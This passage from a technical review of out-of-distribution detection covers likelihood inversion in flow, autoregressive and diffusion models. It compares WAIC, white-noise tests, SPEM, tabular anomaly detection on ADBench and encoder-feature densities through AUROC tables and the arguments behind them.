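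Flows allow another version, based on the latent point's distance from the centre of the Gaussian. Osada and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.479 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while Kim and Yoon found 0.934 with ResFlow. When ResFlow was trained on MNIST, the same statistic had an AUROC of only 0.006 on FashionMNIST.

### Disagreement between models

If unfamiliar images get high density through estimation error, separately trained models may make different errors. Choi and colleagues use this idea in a statistic based on the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

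WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models.

A low value indicates an unfamiliar input. The method uses five models trained from different random starting points, so it takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single model.

| Training set | OOD set | One model | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
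| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |

The SVHN result surprised Choi and colleagues. They had fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to samples from a standard Gaussian and found that WAIC, like density, was highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. WAIC penalises disagreement between models, so it can't correct a high density that all the models assign.

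Nalisnick and colleagues also could not reproduce the SVHN result with five Glow models. The WAIC values of SVHN house numbers overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10 photographs. Changing the optimiser and stopping training early, as in the original experiment, made no difference.

The size of the variance term may help explain the conflict. In the 2018 Glow results, SVHN's average log-likelihood advantage was about 2,290 nats per image. WAIC cancels this advantage if the variance between models is 2,290 higher for house numbers than for photographs. If the variance on photographs is zero, a standard deviation of 48 nats (0.022 bits per dimension) on house numbers is enough. Small differences in training could therefore determine whether WAIC ranks the house numbers above or below the photographs.

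WAIC also depends on the choice of units, because it subtracts a variance, which is in squared units, from an average, which is not. In bits per dimension, the same disagreement between models would subtract only 0.0005 from an advantage of 1.075. WAIC's success on SVHN therefore depends on measuring the log-density of the whole image.

### Testing prediction errors for white noise

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the density with a test of an autoregressive model's prediction errors. An accurate model's errors on familiar images are uncorrelated, so after scaling they form white noise, while its errors on unfamiliar images are more likely to contain patterns.

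The detector subtracts each pixel's predicted mean, scales the errors and computes the Box-Pierce statistic:

Q = D (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²).

Here ρ_l is the correlation between errors l positions apart in the sequence. For independent noise, each lag contributes about 1 to Q. With 3,072 pixel values, a correlation of 0.1 at one lag contributes about 31. The test uses only lags that compare pixels in the same column and colour channel, because other lags mostly add random variation.

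The test needs one pass through the model and accurate predicted means, but not an accurate density. It can also detect some inputs that a typicality test would miss. For example, if the errors repeat every two positions, their total size can be typical, but the test can detect the pattern from their correlation at lag 2.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* compares several statistics on the same autoregressive networks. It also tests a linear model, a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixel values. The table gives AUROC values.

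| Familiar and OOD sets | Network, density | Network, two-sided density | Network, file size subtracted | Network, white noise | Linear, density | Linear, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
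| TinyImageNet, SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

The linear model shows likelihood inversion even more strongly than the neural networks do, so the effect does not require deep networks. Its white-noise test still does better than the network's on five of the six pairs. A detector that uses only correlations between pixel values can therefore tell most of these image sets apart, so high AUROCs on these pairs are weak evidence that a detector recognises an unfamiliar subject.

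A harder test used CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and only those CIFAR-100 classes with different subjects. Both sets come from the same large image collection, so they differ less in texture and processing. The white-noise test scored 0.58 with the autoregressive network and 0.60 with the linear model. It scored 0.84 when the linear model was fitted to a VAE's reconstruction errors instead of the original pixels. This suggests the VAE captured some of the difference in subject, even though the likelihood test on the same errors scored only 0.51.

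### Noise scaled by similarity

Kim and Yoon's detector, semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM), uses noise to lower the density of unfamiliar images without knowing in advance which ones they are. It adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training set:

1. Pass the training images through ResNet-152, a network already trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting features.
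2. For a new image, find λ, its highest cosine similarity to any stored set of features.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the image, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.
4. Compute the noisy image's density under a flow and treat a low density as a sign of unfamiliarity.

SPEM targets the entropy difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. If λ is 0.9 for a photograph and 0.7 for a house number, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 for the photograph and 0.12 for the house number, or about 10 and 31 brightness steps. Its entropy is 5.4 bits per dimension for the photograph and 7.0 for the house number. The difference of 1.6 bits is larger than SVHN's advantage in the 2018 Glow experiment.

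SPEM does not retrain the flow, but it requires the pretrained network, the stored features and a similarity search for every input. Kim and Yoon compared SPEM with other statistics on the same ResFlow models. They also tested a version that replaces the flow's input image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 × (1 − λ). The table gives AUROC values.

| Familiar and OOD sets | Density | File size subtracted | Two-sided density | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity λ only |
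|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

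SPEM performs far better than the statistics that use only the density model and a compressor, but the last two columns suggest that the flow contributes almost nothing to this result. In the noise-only version, the density depends on the image only through the noise level λ. Stronger noise gets lower density, so the flow converts λ into another number that ranks images in nearly the same order.

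The full method, SPEM, keeps the image, but λ alone matched or beat it on nine of the ten pairs that Kim and Yoon tested. On the tenth, SPEM led by 0.0003. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and do not claim that SPEM outperforms similarity. Their comparison with plain density does support the narrower claim that raising the entropy of unfamiliar images can reverse the ranking.

Most of the detection must therefore come from ResNet-152. It learned its features from ImageNet, which covers many of the same kinds of animal and vehicle as CIFAR-10. SPEM needs no labels for the familiar set, but it benefits from the labels used to train ResNet-152. It also does poorly on differences that the network's features don't capture. With MNIST as the familiar set, for example, SPEM scores 0.618 on rotated digits and λ alone scores 0.620.

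Kim and Yoon also tested whether density helps when the similarity measure is weak. They replaced λ with random values that were slightly higher on average for familiar images, which gave λ alone an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as the familiar set, SPEM raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82 on three OOD sets. However, the density of the original images has an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the same three pairs. The flow therefore adds some information to a weak similarity measure, but the noise removes most of the information its density could have contributed.

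## Tabular data and learned features, where likelihood works better

SPEM's success came almost entirely from the features of a pretrained network, which suggests fitting the density to such features instead of to pixels. Likelihood inversion mostly disappears with good features, and it is rare in tables of measurements. Both findings are evidence against the idea that inversion is a general fault of maximum likelihood, since it would then be common in both settings.

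### Anomalies in tables

Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a flow on all 47 tables in ADBench, a standard collection of anomaly-detection tasks, which avoided selecting favourable ones. The flow was NICE, an early design whose volume term is the same for every input. They trained it on half of each table's normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They compared it with 13 other detectors, from nearest-neighbour methods to recent deep networks.

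Plain density had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and the next best averaged 0.836. It scored below 0.5 on only one table, a set of yeast measurements (0.465).

A low AUROC may only mean that a task is hard. Kim and colleagues therefore call a result counterintuitive only if it meets two conditions:

1. More than a share β of the other detectors have a higher AUROC than the density.
2. The smallest lead among those better detectors is larger than γ.

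Glow's inversion on CIFAR-10 against SVHN easily meets both conditions, but the yeast table does not. On yeast, seven of the 13 detectors beat the flow, one of them by 0.0002, and eight of the 13 also score below 0.5. In the main test, no table met the definition at any setting of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6.

The second condition is lenient, because a single detector with a tiny lead is enough to prevent a finding. But the result does not depend on this leniency. The largest lead any detector had over the flow on any table was 0.166, while the gap for Glow on house numbers is more than 0.8.

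A typicality test did worse than plain density on these tables by every overall measure. That makes sense if anomalies seldom have unusually high density, because flagging high-density inputs as well as low-density ones then mostly adds false alarms.

### Dimension and correlation

Kim and colleagues give two reasons why tables differ from images: they have fewer dimensions, and their features are less correlated. For the first, they extend the entropy identity of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Suppose a row has d independent features, each with distribution p in normal rows and q in anomalous ones. Under a perfect model, the average log-density of normal rows minus that of anomalies is

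d × [KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)].

The gap grows in proportion to d, but its sign doesn't depend on d. Having fewer features therefore makes an inversion weaker but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier Gaussian example, where familiar data have variance 1 and unfamiliar data have variance 0.25, the AUROC is 0.2 with two features and 0.02 with ten.

Dimension matters more when anomalies also differ in their average values. For these two Gaussians, anomalies get higher likelihood on average only if the squared distance between the means is less than 0.75d, where d is the number of features. The distance needed to restore the right order is therefore about 2.7 standard deviations with ten features and 48 with 3,072. A few extreme readings can reveal an anomaly in a small table, but the same deviation in an image would make little difference to the total log-likelihood.

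Anomalies in tables may also be more varied than normal rows, in which case a perfect model can't give them higher density on average. The study created artificial anomalies by spreading the data more widely, drawing values uniformly over a slightly enlarged range, moving clusters away from the centre, or breaking the dependence between features. None of these changes lowers the entropy, so it is unsurprising that density scored at least 0.99 on all four types. Nobody has measured how the entropies of normal and anomalous rows compare in the real tables.

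Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimension directly on images. They replaced the pixels with different numbers of independent components, which are combinations of pixel values chosen to be as statistically independent as possible. Their density model was a RealNVP with fully connected networks. The table gives AUROC values.

| Training and OOD sets | 1,024 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|
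| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.998 | 0.948 |

Every value moves towards 0.5 without crossing it, as the formula predicts. The experiment also shows that predicting pixels from their neighbours can't be the only reason flows invert the order, though it may strengthen the inversion. House numbers still received the higher density even though the inputs were independent components, which have no neighbouring pixels, and the networks had no convolutions.

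Shrinking the pictures had a stronger effect. With Glow trained on CelebA, the AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.154 at 32 × 32 pixels to above 0.5 at 8 × 8. The formula doesn't predict this change of sign. Kim and colleagues suggest that shrinking makes neighbouring pixels more alike and so lowers the entropy of detailed pictures most. This fits the view that SVHN's house numbers get higher likelihoods largely because they lack fine detail.

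Having many features is not enough to cause inversion either. Density still scored 0.875 on InternetAds, which has 1,555 features, the most of any table in ADBench.

The study measures correlation indirectly, by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of features. Strong correlation makes this ratio small. The ratio is 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, compared with 0.39 to 0.81 for four example tables. Of the 28 tables on which density ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. The 82% means little without the same percentage for the 19 tables on which density ranked first or second.

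Kim and colleagues left genomic data out of their study because researchers normally condense such data before looking for anomalies. Genomic data can have tens of thousands of closely related features, so it would be the hardest test of both reasons.

One of their artificial tests points to estimation error instead. They trained flows on a Gaussian and used a second Gaussian with the same spread, and so the same entropy, but a different mean as the OOD source. A perfect model would give the familiar source the higher average log-density. But in most of the tests, the AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the dimension rose into the thousands, so a flow can evidently fail in high dimensions for reasons unrelated to entropy. The effect vanished when they changed the networks' activation function, and it did not appear in real data.

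### When low density is the best possible statistic

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that density is the best detector under one assumption about the OOD data. They start from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. It implies that no detector can catch more OOD inputs at a given false-alarm rate than one that ranks inputs by the ratio

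p_OOD(x) / p(x),

where p is the exact density of the familiar data. If the OOD data are uniform over the region where familiar data occur, the numerator is constant. Ranking by this ratio is then the same as ranking by low density, which therefore gives the highest AUROC that any detector can reach. Bishop had already used the same assumption to justify a density threshold.

Sampling raw pixels uniformly produces images of random noise, which density models already detect almost perfectly. Images of house numbers are far from uniformly distributed in pixel space, so the theorem gives no reason to expect density to detect them.

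Whether the assumption holds also depends on the coordinates. Suppose inputs are single numbers x between 0 and 1, the OOD data are uniform, and the familiar density is 1 at x = 0.1 and 2 at x = 0.9. The best detector treats 0.1 as more unusual. Squaring each input divides both densities by 2x, so the familiar density becomes 5 at the point that was 0.1 and about 1.1 at the point that was 0.9. The likelihood ratio at each point is unchanged, but a density threshold now treats the second point as more unusual because the OOD data are no longer uniform.

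Järve and colleagues suggest that some change of coordinates may always make the OOD data uniform. In those coordinates, the density of the familiar data would equal p(x)/p_OOD(x) up to a constant, so thresholding it would be equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test. Finding the coordinates would require knowing the OOD distribution, which a detector does not. They hope that, in practice, the features of a trained network come closer to meeting the uniformity assumption than pixels do.

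### Diffusion models fitted to features

Both 2025 studies of this idea follow the same steps:

1. Pass the familiar training images through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of features.
2. Train a diffusion model on these lists.
3. Encode each new image and compute the density of its features with the probability-flow method.

Ding and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar set and compared it with four OOD sets: OpenImage-O (varied web photographs), a set of textures, iNaturalist (plants and animals), and ImageNet-O (pictures chosen to be close to ImageNet). Training took about 12 minutes on one GPU, and the trained model evaluated 1,500 images per second.

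The table compares density with two detectors that need no labels for the familiar images. One uses the distance to nearby training features. The other, Residual, measures how much of a feature list lies outside the main directions in which familiar features vary. The values are AUROCs averaged over the four OOD sets.

| Encoder | Training of the encoder | Density | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
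|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | With labels | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| Swin | With labels | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| ResNet-50d | With labels | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| DINOv2 | Without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| DINO | Without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| MAE | Without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

Density is competitive with other detectors but not clearly better, and the choice of encoder matters far more than the choice of detector. Giving the diffusion model the ViT classifier's predicted class raises its average to 0.964, about level with ViM, which combines Residual with the classifier's outputs and scores 0.962.

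Järve and colleagues used the OpenOOD benchmark, which divides OOD datasets into near and far sets, and ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the familiar images. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets include SVHN, MNIST and textures. ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The Gaussian in the table is a density model that ignores correlation between features.

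| Familiar set | OOD sets | Diffusion density | Gaussian density | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the diffusion density scores 0.933, while the pixel-based diffusion model that Heng and colleagues tested scored 0.091. The encoder had not trained on house numbers, so the difference is good evidence that the inversion depends on the representation.

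On ImageNet-200, diffusion density is almost no better than guessing on the near sets, and the simple Gaussian beats it. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes. They got much better results, 0.809 and 0.857, from the same network by comparing its denoising errors under the classifier's five most probable classes and checking whether one class fits clearly best. This statistic is closer to a measure of the classifier's confidence than to a density.

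### What the encoder contributes

An encoder trained to recognise objects can discard much of the pixel detail that dominates an image's density. This fits both the explanation based on shared pixel features and the entropy explanation. No encoder can increase the KL divergence between two sources, because it can only lose information. If both density models were perfect, a corrected ranking would therefore have to come from a change in the entropy difference. With real models, it could also come from a better fit. Neither study measured these quantities, so their results can't distinguish between the explanations.

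Lower correlation is a less convincing reason. ADBench also includes ten image and text tasks, which *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes as using fixed features from pretrained networks such as ResNet. Kim and colleagues found that density beat six deep detectors on nine of these tasks, and they attribute this partly to weaker correlation. But they estimate that the 512-dimensional features have an intrinsic dimension of 23 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for SVHN. The ratios of intrinsic to total dimension, 0.045 and 0.035, are still about a tenth of those for typical tables.

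Unfamiliar images can still receive higher density than familiar ones when a model uses learned features instead of pixels. With MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, Ding and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.414 for iNaturalist, so its pictures of plants and animals usually received higher density than ImageNet pictures. The other two detectors also scored below 0.5. This may be because an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels keeps more of the detail that causes errors in pixel models.

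The encoder may also have learned from data like the OOD set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examines classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the images in one of the paper's OOD sets. This pretraining sharply improved detection of that set but hardly changed accuracy on the familiar images. The ViT encoder that gave Ding and colleagues their best results was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so part of its advantage may come from having seen images like those in the OOD set.

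Their medical test raises a similar question. They treated images of healthy tissue as familiar and images containing tumours as OOD. Density scored 0.613 with DINO, which had trained on ordinary photographs, but 0.815 and 0.894 with two encoders trained on tissue images. The encoder that scored 0.815 had trained partly on TCGA, a large collection of cancer samples. No labels were needed, but that encoder had already learned from the kind of tissue they treated as unfamiliar.

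Different encoders keep different information, so one option is to use several. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits a separate diffusion model to each encoder's features and combines the results. A single model of all the features needed 2.3 times as many parameters and converged to a product of the separate densities, so modelling the features jointly brought no benefit.

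### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the problem goes beyond the choice of representation. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are unusual, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different source, and the answers can differ even with an excellent encoder.

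In one experiment, a classifier was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. This task did not require distinguishing cats from dogs, so the classifier's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures the distance to the nearest class average relative to the usual spread of features, scored only 0.537 on dogs. The same overlap would limit even a perfect density model of these features.

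The paper estimates how much of the error is unavoidable by training a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features. Even this oracle, which has information that no real detector has, had an error of more than 5% on a difficult ImageNet test with the largest DINOv2 encoder. This is only an estimate of the limit, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find.

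Features that do not help separate in-distribution from OOD data are a second source of error. Using OOD data to choose the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection of others worse, so nobody can choose directions in advance that suit every kind of unfamiliar input.

The same objection applies to density, because p(x) alone does not give the numerator of the likelihood ratio. In the paper's example, the familiar set has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and breeds are equally common within each species, a model of breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. It therefore ranks every dog as more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help a user who wants to detect other animals. A model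 of species alone would avoid this, but choosing that level of detail requires knowing what should count as unfamiliar.

The two lines of research have conflicting results on whether a better density model improves detection. Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 features and found that models with better likelihood also had better detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* fitted Gaussians to ResNet-50 features and gradually replaced their measured covariance with equal variance in every direction. Detection improved steadily as the fit became worse.

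The two results are compatible, because more training can improve the estimate of one density, whereas changing the covariance changes how much each direction contributes to the score. The second result also offers another explanation for the Gaussian's success on ImageNet-200, since a cruder model can be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs even if it doesn't fit the data better.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) is the closest thing to a reply, and it largely agrees. It finds a similar gap between oracles and real detectors on other tests, and it treats the covariance result as support for its own analysis. Its main addition is the finding that the OOD set of one widely used benchmark included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so an AUROC far below 0.5 can come from a faulty test as well as from a faulty model. Correcting the test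 would not help with the dogs and cats, because their features overlap.
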